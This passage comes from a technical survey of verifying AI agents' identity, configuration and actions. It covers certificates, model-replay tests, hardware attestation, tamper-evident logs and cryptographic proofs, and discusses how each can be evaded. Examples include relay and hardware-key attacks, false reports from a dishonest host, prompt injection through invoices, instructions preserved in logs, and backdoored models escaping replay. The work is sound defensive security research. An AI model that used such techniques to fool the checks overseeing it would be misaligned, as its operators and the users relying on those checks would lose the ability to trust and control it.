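The overall figure of 84% is an average over a chosen list of attacks, and including more certificate attacks would have raised it. Some of the values in the average were inferred, because the experimenters tested the expired certificate, the cross-organisation certificate and the altered prompt only at the baseline and the deciding layer. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the figure rose from 40% to 80%.

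The checks add very little delay. For a request with one database call, they took about 174 microseconds in total, including 151 for signatures and certificates, whereas a model call usually takes seconds. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with ATI (92%) as without it (91%).

### Limits of the simulation

All eight organisations ran inside one process on one computer. The monitor could read the model's name and the prompt directly, so nobody had to sign or send a report. The 174 microseconds therefore exclude the time needed for a signed report, network communication and hashing the prompt. In the cross-organisation example, the receiving side checks its own agent's configuration but checks only the identity of the caller. The signed reports in the procedure above belong to the separate software package, for which Nguyen and Husain give no attack results.

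The simulation checks identity, certificate and configuration once, when a request enters the federation. If the first agent passes the job to a second agent in another office, the simulation does not check the second agent's model or prompt. When a request crosses to another organisation, the only entry check is whether that organisation has been revoked, though the Policy rules still apply to every database call. A real deployment should repeat the other checks at each hop, as the paper recommends.

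The test of credential theft is narrower than its labels suggest, because the "stolen certificate" comes from an authority outside the federation. Nguyen and Husain argue that a thief who has a genuine certificate but not its private key can't produce a valid signature. This follows from how signatures work, but they didn't measure it, because the simulation creates and checks each signature in the same place.

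The check on tools is also fairly weak. It compares the names of the function and its source file, so someone who edits the code without renaming either would apparently get past it.

More importantly, a configuration check does not protect the invoice agent from the hijacker, because her instructions arrive in an invoice and leave the model, tools and system prompt unchanged.

### Tying the certificate to the tools

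Zhou's design deals more thoroughly with tools, which an agent may gain or lose while it runs. The issuer makes an entry for each tool with its identifier, version, a hash h of its source code and its permissions P. It puts the entries into a standard order and hashes the whole list:

H = SHA-256((id₁, version₁, h₁, P₁), (id₂, version₂, h₂, P₂), …)

The agent's certificate includes the hash H. On each request, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and grants access only if it matches H. A new tool, a new version or one changed line of code changes the hash, so the agent then needs a new certificate. The hash doesn't cover conversations or user preferences, so the invoice agent can learn about a new supplier without needing a new certificate.

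Hashing a list of ten tools took about 5 microseconds. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, which software can easily handle. Approving the updates is harder. Zhou suggests wildcards, such as accepting any 2.x version of a search tool, but then a malicious update numbered 2.7 would also pass.

When a tool's code is secret, the issuer can hash only the public description (the name, version and input format), so the tool's owner can change the code without changing the hash. For tools that run scripts, the certificate correctly records that the agent can run code, but this gives almost no information about what the code will do.

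A vendor may also not want every service to see its tool list. With a signature scheme called BBS+, the agent can prove that its tools match the certificate while showing only some of the entries. In Zhou's tests, checking an ordinary certificate took about 0.1 milliseconds and checking a BBS+ proof took 13.8 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for a payment.

### Testing which model answered

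Zhou ran the complete system on a team of five agents that made real calls to Claude models, and staged seven attacks. The system detected all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs.

Checking the declared model name exposed one attack but not another. In the first, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent was using Claude Haiku 4.5. In the second, the agent declared the right model but returned text written by the attacker, and every certificate check passed. Zhou's system detected the fraud only afterwards, by giving the declared model the same input and comparing the answers.

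This replay test depends on a model giving nearly the same answer twice. Zhou scores two answers by the share of positions at which they have the same character, relative to the length of the longer answer. The score is strict, since one extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it. Zhou measured nine models from seven providers at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always pick its most likely next word:

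| Model | Average match with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The average match score between two different models was 0.114. Replay is therefore a strong test for Haiku but close to useless for Kimi, which scores hardly higher against itself than it would against a different model. Across all nine models, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms still added up to about 43 percentage points at the best cut-off, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

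A verifier can repeat the test on randomly chosen requests. If a substitute model would fail on a fraction p of the agent's requests, the chance that it passes n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the verifier can conclude with 99% confidence that p is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is about 9% for 50 tests and 2.3% for 200.

This bound works well against a vendor that quietly moves every customer to a cheaper model, but badly against fraud, because a thief may need only one payment. An agent that returns altered answers to one request in a thousand would pass 200 tests about 82% of the time.

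Zhou found that secretly retrained models were easier to catch than this suggests. Zhou planted hidden triggers in three small open models, and the retraining also changed their answers to ordinary prompts. Replay detected at least 90% of the retrained models in every configuration. Zhou leaves open whether subtler retraining would escape detection. A dishonest host could also run the approved model for nearly all requests and write the few remaining answers itself, which would require no retraining.

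To replay a run, the verifier also needs the original input and access to the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. In a chain of agents, one that can't be replayed limits what replay can show about all the later ones. For example, if the payment checker's model can't be replayed, a successful replay of the invoice agent shows only that it processed the checker's answer correctly, and that answer may have been invented.

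The model's provider could supply better evidence, since the harness can show only which model it requested. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual IETF draft that expired in October, proposes that the provider sign every output. A signed deployment record would tie the signing key to a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Each output's signature would then cover that hash, the output, the time and optionally the request. The draft lists a provider silently switching to a weaker model as a threat, but because the provider makes the signatures, it could run the weaker model to save money and sign the old hash. The deployment record has a field for evidence from the hardware, and most of the record's value against this threat depends on that field.

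### A report from a dishonest host

The same problem affects every report in this section that comes from the agent's own host. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI can detect changes on a trustworthy host but not false reports from a compromised one.

The vendor could easily cheat by keeping a copy of the approved prompt on disk and running the invoice agent with a different one. For every request, its software would hash the copy, list the approved model and tools, and sign the report with the genuine key. The payment service would find a valid signature, a recent timestamp, and a prompt hash, model and tools that match the approved ones. A nonce wouldn't help, because the software can include it in a false report too.

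An outside proxy can detect a call to a tool that isn't on the list, but only if the call passes through it. It can't see the prompt. To rule out a false report, something the host doesn't control, such as the processor, has to do the measuring and signing.

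## Hardware attestation of the software an agent runs

Many server processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor encrypts this area, hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the operating system can't reach. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. If the technology works, the vendor can no longer run the invoice agent with one prompt and report another, though it can still switch the agent off.

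Intel SGX protects a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP suit an agent made of many programs because they protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves also isolate a virtual machine, but the user has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly.

### Checking the agent before it connects

For the invoice agent, the procedure would go like this:

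1. The vendor publishes the harness's source code and an exact recipe for building it. A reviewer reads the source, follows the recipe and hashes the result, which gives the expected measurement m*.
2. The vendor's server loads the harness into protected memory, and the processor hashes it. This is the actual measurement m.
3. Inside the protected memory, the harness generates a key pair for its connections, with public key pk.
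4. The payment service sends a nonce n.
5. The harness combines the nonce and a hash of its public key into a commitment d, and asks the processor for a report.
6. The processor signs m and d with its attestation key.
7. The payment service, or a verifier it trusts, follows the certificates from the attestation key up to the processor maker's root certificate. It also checks that the firmware is current and that debugging is off, since a debugger could read the protected memory.
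8. It compares m with m*, and recomputes d from its own nonce and the public key that the connection is using. It accepts the agent only if both match.

In symbols, the harness and the processor compute

d = SHA-256(n ‖ SHA-256(pk))

σ = Sign(attestation key, m ‖ d)

An agent can also attest to a single output r by committing to it and the input x with d = SHA-256(x ‖ r). Anyone who has the input, the output and the signed report can later check that they match.

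Step 1 requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Build tools often insert the time or a folder name into the file, so the reviewer's hash differs from the vendor's even when both built the same source code. Without a reproducible build, the reviewer has to trust the vendor's claim about which source code produced m.

The measurement covers only what the server loads at the start. If the harness fetches its prompt from a database afterwards, a new prompt doesn't change m. To cover the prompt, either the vendor has to build it into the measured file, or the measured code has to hash it and include that hash in d.

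### Without the nonce or the connection key

Suppose a thief copies the harness's private connection key through a bug and records a report from the same day. The vendor notices and restarts the harness with a new key. If d contained only the hash of the public key, the thief could present the old report and use the old key months later, and every check would pass. If d also contains the nonce, the thief needs a new signature over the old key, which the restarted harness won't request.

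If d contained only the nonce, a dishonest vendor could cheat with two machines, one running the approved harness in protected memory and the other running a modified harness on ordinary hardware. The payment service would connect to the second machine and send its nonce. The second machine would forward the nonce to the first, receive a genuine and fresh report, and pass it back. The payment service would accept the report and then take payment requests from the modified harness. Including the approved harness's key in d prevents this, because the second machine's connection uses a different key.

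Tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection has been difficult in real protocols. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of doing this. None stopped relay attacks, and the affected products included Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, is more optimistic about designs that commit to the server's certificate as well as a nonce. A relay then works only if the certificate's private key or the processor's attestation key has leaked. However, Sakurai assumes that bugs in the protected software don't leak the connection key, which is an optimistic assumption for a harness that regularly reads invoices from strangers. Sakurai also expects an IETF proposal that performs attestation after the connection opens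 to prevent relays.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A vendor may be willing to publish its safety checks but not its prompt. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest only the checks. The hardware measures a public wrapper containing a guardrail, which filters the agent's inputs, outputs and, where needed, tool calls. The wrapper then loads the developer's agent, which stays secret and unmeasured. For each answer, the wrapper commits to the question and the answer and returns a signed report. The report shows the user that this guardrail code handled the exchange, without revealing anything about the agent.

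Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model and a Nitro Enclave as the protected environment. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the answer in another 100, and verification correctly failed every time.

The enclave slowed responses and guardrail checks by 25% to 38%. The paper's average of 34% is rough because the individual timings varied widely and depended on outside services. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave has to keep the entire guardrail runtime in memory.

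Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the tests, caught only 54% of unsafe messages. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against it until harmful answers get through. A bug in the wrapper might also let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and skip the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the secret part to prompts, which can't execute anything.

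Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the attestation report covers the code that sent it messages and acted on its verdicts, but not the model itself. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

### The Trusted Agent Platform

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that also attests the agent and its model. Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine, on a base called the Trusted Agent Platform. Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine would be simpler, but each one took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware limits a server to roughly 500 such machines.

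Omega divides the machine into three privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and measures the other components during startup. The platform runs at the middle level, along with an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their tool calls against a policy. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, so a hijacked agent shouldn't be able to read or change the software that supervises it. The model runs on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, which has its own protected mode and attestation report.

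A user attests the platform once and receives a signed report. The report's commitment contains the user's nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's report and a hash of a public key, so one signature links both processors and the connection. Omega measures the agent's code, the model and the agent provider's policy when it first loads them, and stores the hashes. After each task, it hashes the input, the user's policy and the result, and returns a report that combines the new hashes with the stored ones and a new nonce. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation because Omega measures only what is new.

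For the invoice agent, this would close a gap from the previous section by letting the customer check which model weights produced an answer, provided the vendor uses a model it can run itself.

In Omega, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of this work, but attesting the input and output adds about 0.2 seconds per task. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on replica websites, Omega's latency was on average 36% higher than that of ordinary containers and 7% higher than that of unprotected virtual machines. Those comparisons exclude the time spent on measurement.

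The prototype ran without the separation into privilege levels or the measured startup, so it didn't test whether the separation would contain a hijacked agent. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the total time. They also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that a valid report means a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are sound, and physical attacks are outside the design's scope.

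### An attested router for model APIs

The invoice agent's messages to and from its model may pass through other companies. Many agents reach model providers through a router, a service that offers several providers at one address and handles accounts and billing. The router decrypts everything that passes through it. If the model returns a payment to supplier 12, a dishonest operator of the router could substitute a different account, and the harness would sign the altered payment with its genuine key.

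Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, move the decryption into a Nitro Enclave. The enclave contains a relay of only 851 lines of code, which passes messages on unchanged and sends them only to addresses built into the measured file. Accounts and billing stay on the ordinary server, which receives encrypted traffic and usage figures but no message text.

A small program on the customer's side checks the enclave's report before sending anything. It verifies the signature and its certificates, makes sure debugging is off, and confirms that the report contains the expected measurement, the program's own nonce and the hash of the connection's certificate. With some earlier attested gateways, the customer could check only after sending the prompt and receiving the answer.

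The relay's build is reproducible, and its operator records every version in a public log that nobody can rewrite undetected, so the operator can't get one customer to accept a measurement that it hides from the others. To test whether outsiders could realistically review the code, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small test version. The coding agent Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The result is encouraging for a program of this size, though planted faults may be easier to find than those hidden by a clever author.

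For small requests, the relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same code on an ordinary server added 3.7, so the protection accounted for 2.0 of the 5.7. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds, and a 4-megabyte request took 183. The attested router blocked four attacks that succeeded against a plain router: rewriting tool calls, swapping software packages, attacking only on chosen triggers, and scanning for secrets. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may be able to reconstruct text from these.

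### A correct measurement of harmful code

A matching measurement shows which code is running, but not whether that code is secure. If the approved harness had a bug that let anyone start a payment, its report would still verify. Like a configuration check, hardware attestation also doesn't stop an attacker who hijacks the agent by putting instructions in the data it reads, because the measured code stays the same.

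*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, notes that the evidence is only as useful as the relying party's ability to interpret it. The payment service can't review every new version of every customer's agent, so it would probably accept a list of measurements from a reviewer it trusts. If the vendor releases a new harness every week, somebody has to review each one. Xie and colleagues keep the reviewing manageable by leaving parts that change often, such as billing, outside the measured code.

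An agent sometimes has to decide whether to trust a protected environment, for instance before sharing trade secrets with another company's agent. Language models are unreliable at this. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play an inventor's agent in a negotiation. One of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.445 when the prompt merely claimed that the environment was protected. It rose only to 0.468 when a tool also reported a successful attestation, and fell to 0.091 when the tool reported a failure.

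Although the average rise was small, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed far more after a successful check than before it, and GPT-4o revealed far less. The experiment used simulated attestations, but a model would receive only text from the tool even if they were real. It makes more sense for ordinary code to check the report and withhold the data if the check fails.

### Auditing code that nobody may read

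Most vendors don't want to publish their harness or prompt, and the payment service can't judge either of them from a hash.

One proposed solution is to audit the code inside a protected environment. Jin and colleagues describe a 2025 design of this kind by Schnabl and others, called attestable audits, which lets users confirm that the model they are communicating with has passed security audits. For the invoice agent, the vendor and an auditor might agree on a public test program. The program loads the secret harness into protected memory, runs its tests and commits to

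d = SHA-256(hash of the harness ‖ test results)

The processor signs this commitment together with the measurement of the test program. The payment service can then check that the running agent has the same hash as the harness that passed. Neither the auditor nor the payment service has to read the vendor's code.

The audit can miss behaviour that its tests don't trigger. A thousand trials could show that the harness refuses payments above €2,000, but would be unlikely to uncover a hidden rule that pays a particular account on a particular date. The vendor also has to repeat the audit after each change, which Jin and colleagues consider a drawback compared with attesting a guardrail that others have already tested.

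### Closed models behind an API

If the invoice agent uses a closed model, the model runs on the provider's computers, where neither the vendor's processor nor an attested router can measure it. Xie and colleagues treat the provider as an ordinary website and assume it is honest. The enclave can check the provider's web certificate and pass the answer on unaltered. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for trusted hardware that fetches outside data, which can show which site the data came from but not whether the data is correct. Cryptographic proofs of a web session also have this limit.

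A provider that quietly substituted a cheaper model would therefore pass all the checks in this section. Customers can rule this out only if the provider runs its model in protected hardware and lets them verify the reports, much as Omega does for open models. The provider could still keep the weights secret and publish only their hash. Without the provider's participation, customers have only statistical tests like Zhou's, which are too weak to detect a single altered answer.

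### Attacks on the hardware

All of these designs assume that nobody can read the protected memory or obtain the attestation key. In 2025, three groups of attacks showed that people with physical access to a server could do both with cheap equipment. The attackers placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory to observe or alter the encrypted traffic. A major reason these attacks work is that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated values leave visible patterns.

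WireTap mainly broke the confidentiality of Intel SGX with a setup that cost about $1,000, while Battering RAM mainly attacked integrity with equipment that cost less than $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). Both worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended these attacks to newer DDR5 memory for less than $1,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose reported status was fully up to date, and could then sign reports for software running with no protection. They also presented a report from an Nvidia graphics processor in someone else's computer as their own.

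An attacker who extracts an attestation key from a single server he owns can run any software and claim it is the approved harness. The certificates, nonce and measurement would all pass verification, so for the payment service this is as serious as the theft of an issuer's key.

The processor makers do not consider this their problem to fix. Intel said its memory encryption was never meant to withstand such physical attacks and that it would not issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. It recommended a stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM and advised relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected. Intel kept this position in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also declared physical attacks out of scope and announced no countermeasures in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

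In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that $159 worth of parts could make a server keep old memory contents that it should have overwritten. On Intel TDX, this let the researchers replace the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one, even in the stronger integrity mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first active attack of this kind on DDR5 memory. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD. Both companies again placed the attack outside their threat models.

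Other attacks need no physical access, which makes them more relevant to a dishonest vendor or a remote intruder who controls a server. *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected AMD machine. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) describes another that let the host forge attestation reports. AMD released updates for both, so a verifier should reject machines with older firmware.

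That check may not help with AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from which a Milan chip derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret can compute the chip's key for any firmware version, including one the machine isn't running.

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | Makers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
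| WireTap, Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical access | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host's software | AMD released updates |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host's firmware | AMD released updates |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

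### Proving where the processor is

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix, and proposes that verifiers also check who has physical control of the machine. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the maker's certificates. A cloud provider signs a certificate for each identifier in its data centres, and the verifier checks that the processor's identifier matches one of these certificates. This still works if an attacker has extracted a key from their own server, because the maker's certificate ties that key to a chip the cloud provider hasn't certified.

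The comparison added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware. Intel and AMD have similar mechanisms for their own processors, though AMD's is meant for cloud providers. An industry group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, maintains a shared registry of chips and their locations. The registry requires more demanding checks, such as having members witness a machine in person, but doesn't depend on trusting a single organisation.

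These certificates don't protect against the organisation that signs them. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways an attacker could reach a machine in a data centre. If the invoice agent's vendor rents its server from a large cloud provider, hardware attestation is reasonably good evidence against the vendor, who can't open the machine. If the vendor owns the server, the evidence is weak, because the vendor could physically attack it.

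### Keeping the agent's key inside

Hardware attestation also gives the invoice agent a safer place to keep its signing key. When the harness generates the key in protected memory and never exports it, the key doesn't end up in a configuration file, log or backup. A thief who copies the vendor's disk doesn't get the key, and an administrator who inspects the server's memory sees only ciphertext.

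The issuer can also require attestation before it signs a certificate for that key. Sakurai cites a SPIRE plugin by Pontes and colleagues that makes the SPIRE server check the hardware report first on protected AMD machines. The dishonest host controls the operating system that ordinary SPIRE relies on to identify each process, but with the plugin it would have to defeat the processor's protection. The payment service can still check an ordinary certificate, but it then relies on the SPIRE server to have checked the hardware.

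None of this controls what the key signs, so the hijacker can still use the harness as a signing oracle. If scripts run in the same protected area, a hijacked agent could also write one that reads the key from memory.

The vendor should therefore isolate the key from the agent's tools, in a small measured component that checks each payment against fixed rules before signing it. A valid signature is then evidence that the check ran, much as a Proof-of-Guardrail report is evidence that the filter ran. The hijacker can still obtain signatures, but only on payments the rules allow.

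Those rules may depend on saved data, such as the total paid so far today. The protected environment loses its memory when it restarts, so it has to store the total on the vendor's disk. Encryption prevents the vendor from editing the file, but not from restoring this morning's copy and resetting the total to zero. Omega deals with this by numbering its stored records with a trusted counter that can only increase. Xie and colleagues' relay avoids the problem by storing nothing between requests.

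Bearer tokens are less protected than signing keys because they leave the environment with every request. Signing keys aren't completely safe either. Chuang and colleagues extracted an application's private key directly from an SGX environment, and The Hacker News reports that StackWarp can recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature. The issuer should therefore keep certificates short-lived and be able to revoke them, even when the key is in protected memory.

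## Signed records and proofs of what an agent did

Suppose customer 17 finds a payment of €18,400 to an account nobody recognises and asks the vendor what the invoice agent did that afternoon. The vendor can send its log, but the vendor has had days to edit it. Hardware attestation doesn't settle the question, because it reports on the harness's code and doesn't list past actions. The customer needs either a record that the vendor can't rewrite or evidence from outside the vendor's server.

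### A three-entry log

A hash chain exposes later edits because each entry's hash also depends on everything before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ entryᵢ)

Here h₀ is an agreed starting value. On the afternoon in question, the harness writes three entries (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| i | Entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:03, read 14 invoices | h₁ = `5d0c…` |
| 2 | 14:00:09, paid €18,400 to account 77 | h₂ = `a91f…` |
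| 3 | 14:00:15, paid €1,840 to supplier 12 | h₃ = `3be7…` |

The harness signs h₃ and sends it to the customer at 14:01.

A week later, a dishonest administrator changes the amount in entry 2 to €1,840. An auditor recomputes the chain. The first hash is still `5d0c…`, but the second is now `c246…`, which changes the third to `08fa…`. The signature covers `3be7…`, so it no longer verifies. If the log also stores every hash, the auditor can trace the problem to entry 2 by finding the first mismatch.

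An administrator who has the signing key could recompute the hashes and sign the new ending. The forged log would be internally consistent, and only the customer's copy of `3be7…` would expose it. That copy would also reveal a deleted ending, which the log alone would not, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own. However, the customer could lose the copy, or the vendor could dispute it. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) therefore uses a transparency service, which registers each record and returns a signed receipt, so that nobody can later deny the record existed.

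### Missing and false entries

The chain can't reveal a payment that the harness never logged, or an entry that was false when written, such as "paid €1,840" when the harness sent €18,400. In both cases, every hash and signature is correct.

In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) acknowledge both problems. Their IETF draft defines a common format for signed records of messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. A separate field names the program that made the record, so a reader can judge whether the agent was recording itself. The timestamps are unverified claims by the signer, who can also later claim that someone stole the key. The first version was an individual draft, set to expire on 29 August 2026.

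The best way to find a missing entry is to compare the log with another party's records. The payment service's ledger shows €18,400 leaving at 14:00:09, regardless of what the vendor logged. But if the harness secretly copied the invoices to another disk on the vendor's server, no outside party would have a record of it.

Full records also create risks. They may contain bank details or credentials, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that malicious instructions preserved in a record may take effect again when another AI system processes it. An auditor who asks a model to review the invoice agent's log could therefore expose that model to the hijacker's instructions. A later IETF proposal would put the records in vCon, a format for recorded conversations, partly so that an operator can remove one sensitive entry and keep the rest.

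### Web proofs of a model's answers

The model provider also saw part of what happened, because the harness sent it the prompt and received its answer. But a recording of that encrypted connection proves nothing to the customer. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same session keys, so the vendor could encrypt an answer it wrote itself and claim the provider had sent it.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, solve this with web proofs, which add a third party called a notary:

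1. The harness opens a connection to the provider. The harness and the notary run the client's side jointly, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. The provider sees an ordinary connection and returns its answer. The harness can read the answer, but the notary can't.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
4. The harness gives the payment service this commitment and selected parts of the transcript. It can reveal the payment the model requested and hide the vendor's API key.
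5. The payment service checks the notary's signature and the provider's identity, and confirms that the payment matches the model's answer.

The service also needs to know what to expect, so VET provides an Agent Identity Document that lists the model, the provider's address, the notary's public key, and hashes of the functions that build requests and read responses. The document's hash is the agent's identifier, so an agent with a different model has a different identifier. Each tool has its own entry and can use a different kind of proof.

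Grigor and colleagues timed calls with a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte response:

| Model | Ordinary call | First call with a web proof | 32nd call with a web proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

Later calls take longer because each request contains the whole conversation so far, and the joint connection takes longer to set up when it has to carry more data. The test notary allowed 64 kilobytes in each direction. By the 32nd call, the history alone is about 47 kilobytes, so an agent that reads long invoices would soon reach the limit. Summarising older messages would help.

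The delay is acceptable for a payment. In a case study, a trading agent took 5.8 seconds per decision with web proofs and 4.2 seconds with a proxy in protected hardware. The agent used the proxy for public market prices, which don't need to be kept secret, and web proofs for the model.

The payment service still has to trust the notary, because a notary that colludes with the vendor can forge a conversation. Running the notary in protected hardware reduces this risk, but it lengthened a 32-call session by about 12%. The service must also trust that the provider is running the model it names.

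VET doesn't stop the vendor from choosing among genuine answers. The vendor could ask the model the same question twenty times and show only the answer it likes, or present an old proof as new. Hiding too much of the transcript also weakens the proof, because the hidden part of the input might have contained an instruction to request this exact payment. Grigor and colleagues suggest using timestamps or public random values to guard against reused proofs, but they leave the problem of withheld answers to future work.

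### Signatures across several intermediaries

If a provider is willing to sign its answers, no notary is needed. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a field to the response in which an issuer signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the answer. Unlike a TLS recording, this signature is proof to anyone who trusts the issuer's key.

Companies between the harness and the model often change messages for good reasons, which makes verification harder. Suppose the customer's gateway adds a company policy to the prompt, and a router then renames an outdated setting. The gateway signs a receipt linking the hash of the original request, r₀, to the hash of its changed version, r₁. The router signs another linking r₁ to the hash of the version it sends on, r₂. The final signature covers r₀, r₂ and the answer. The harness checks that the receipts link r₀ to r₂ without a gap and that it trusts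 every signer. Similar receipts cover changes to the answer, such as removing personal data.

If the router secretly replaced the payee in a signed answer, the hashes would no longer match. If a trusted router signed a receipt for the change, the signatures would verify, but the receipt would identify the router as responsible. The attested router from the previous section is stricter because its measured code passes messages on unchanged.

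AEX links the pieces of a streamed answer in a hash chain that starts from the request, so the harness can detect a missing, reordered or cut-off piece. Checking took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in a prototype with a simulated provider on one machine.

Guan is careful to list what a valid AEX signature does not prove:

- that the answer is true
- that the provider used particular model weights or hardware
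- that no hidden prompt, document search or policy system influenced the answer
- that the client can see every intermediate version of the answer
- that a change by a trusted intermediary was correct, reasonable or as small as possible

A dishonest issuer can sign anything, so AEX gives less protection against the provider than against the companies in between. Providers must also adopt AEX, whereas web proofs work with their existing services.

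### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret facts behind it. For example, Maria's approval limit may be confidential, but the invoice agent could prove that €1,840 is below it. More generally, the prover shows that it knows a secret input w for which a program f and a public input x give the result y:

f(x, w) = y

The prover turns the program's run into a long list of equations that connect each intermediate value to earlier ones, and commits to all the values. It must then answer randomly chosen tests that combine many equations. A false step makes almost every test fail, so the verifier can be confident that the run was correct without repeating it. Random masking values stop the answers from revealing w. Some systems leave out the masking because they only need a quick check, so their proofs are not zero-knowledge.

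#### Proving which program ran

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to make an agent's program part of its identity. The agent's identifier includes a cryptographic commitment to its code, and a proof verifies only if that code ran. Someone who steals the agent's signing key but runs a different program can't produce a valid proof.

One system uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which turns each processor instruction into equations, to prove the execution of an ordinary program. It first proves that the user's face matches a stored template, then that the agent's configuration matches a hash on a blockchain, and then it proves each turn of the agent's work. Every proof also verifies the previous one, so nobody can skip or reorder a turn.

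| Step | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

On an Apple M1 computer, the five proofs took 2 minutes and 42 seconds in total, although the program itself ran for less than 20 milliseconds at each step. According to the paper's analysis, proof size should stay constant, but the measured proofs grew by about 250 kilobytes per step, which would become a problem over hundreds of turns.

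The proof covers the harness but not the language model, which runs on a remote server. Lin and colleagues rely on a proof of the TLS session for the model's answers. As they describe it, the agent's own machine records the session and holds its keys, with no notary. That seems to leave the weakness described above, because a dishonest host with the keys could encrypt a false answer. The face check has a similar gap, because the proof shows that two face templates match but not that one of them came from a camera. A host that can read the stored template could submit it twice.

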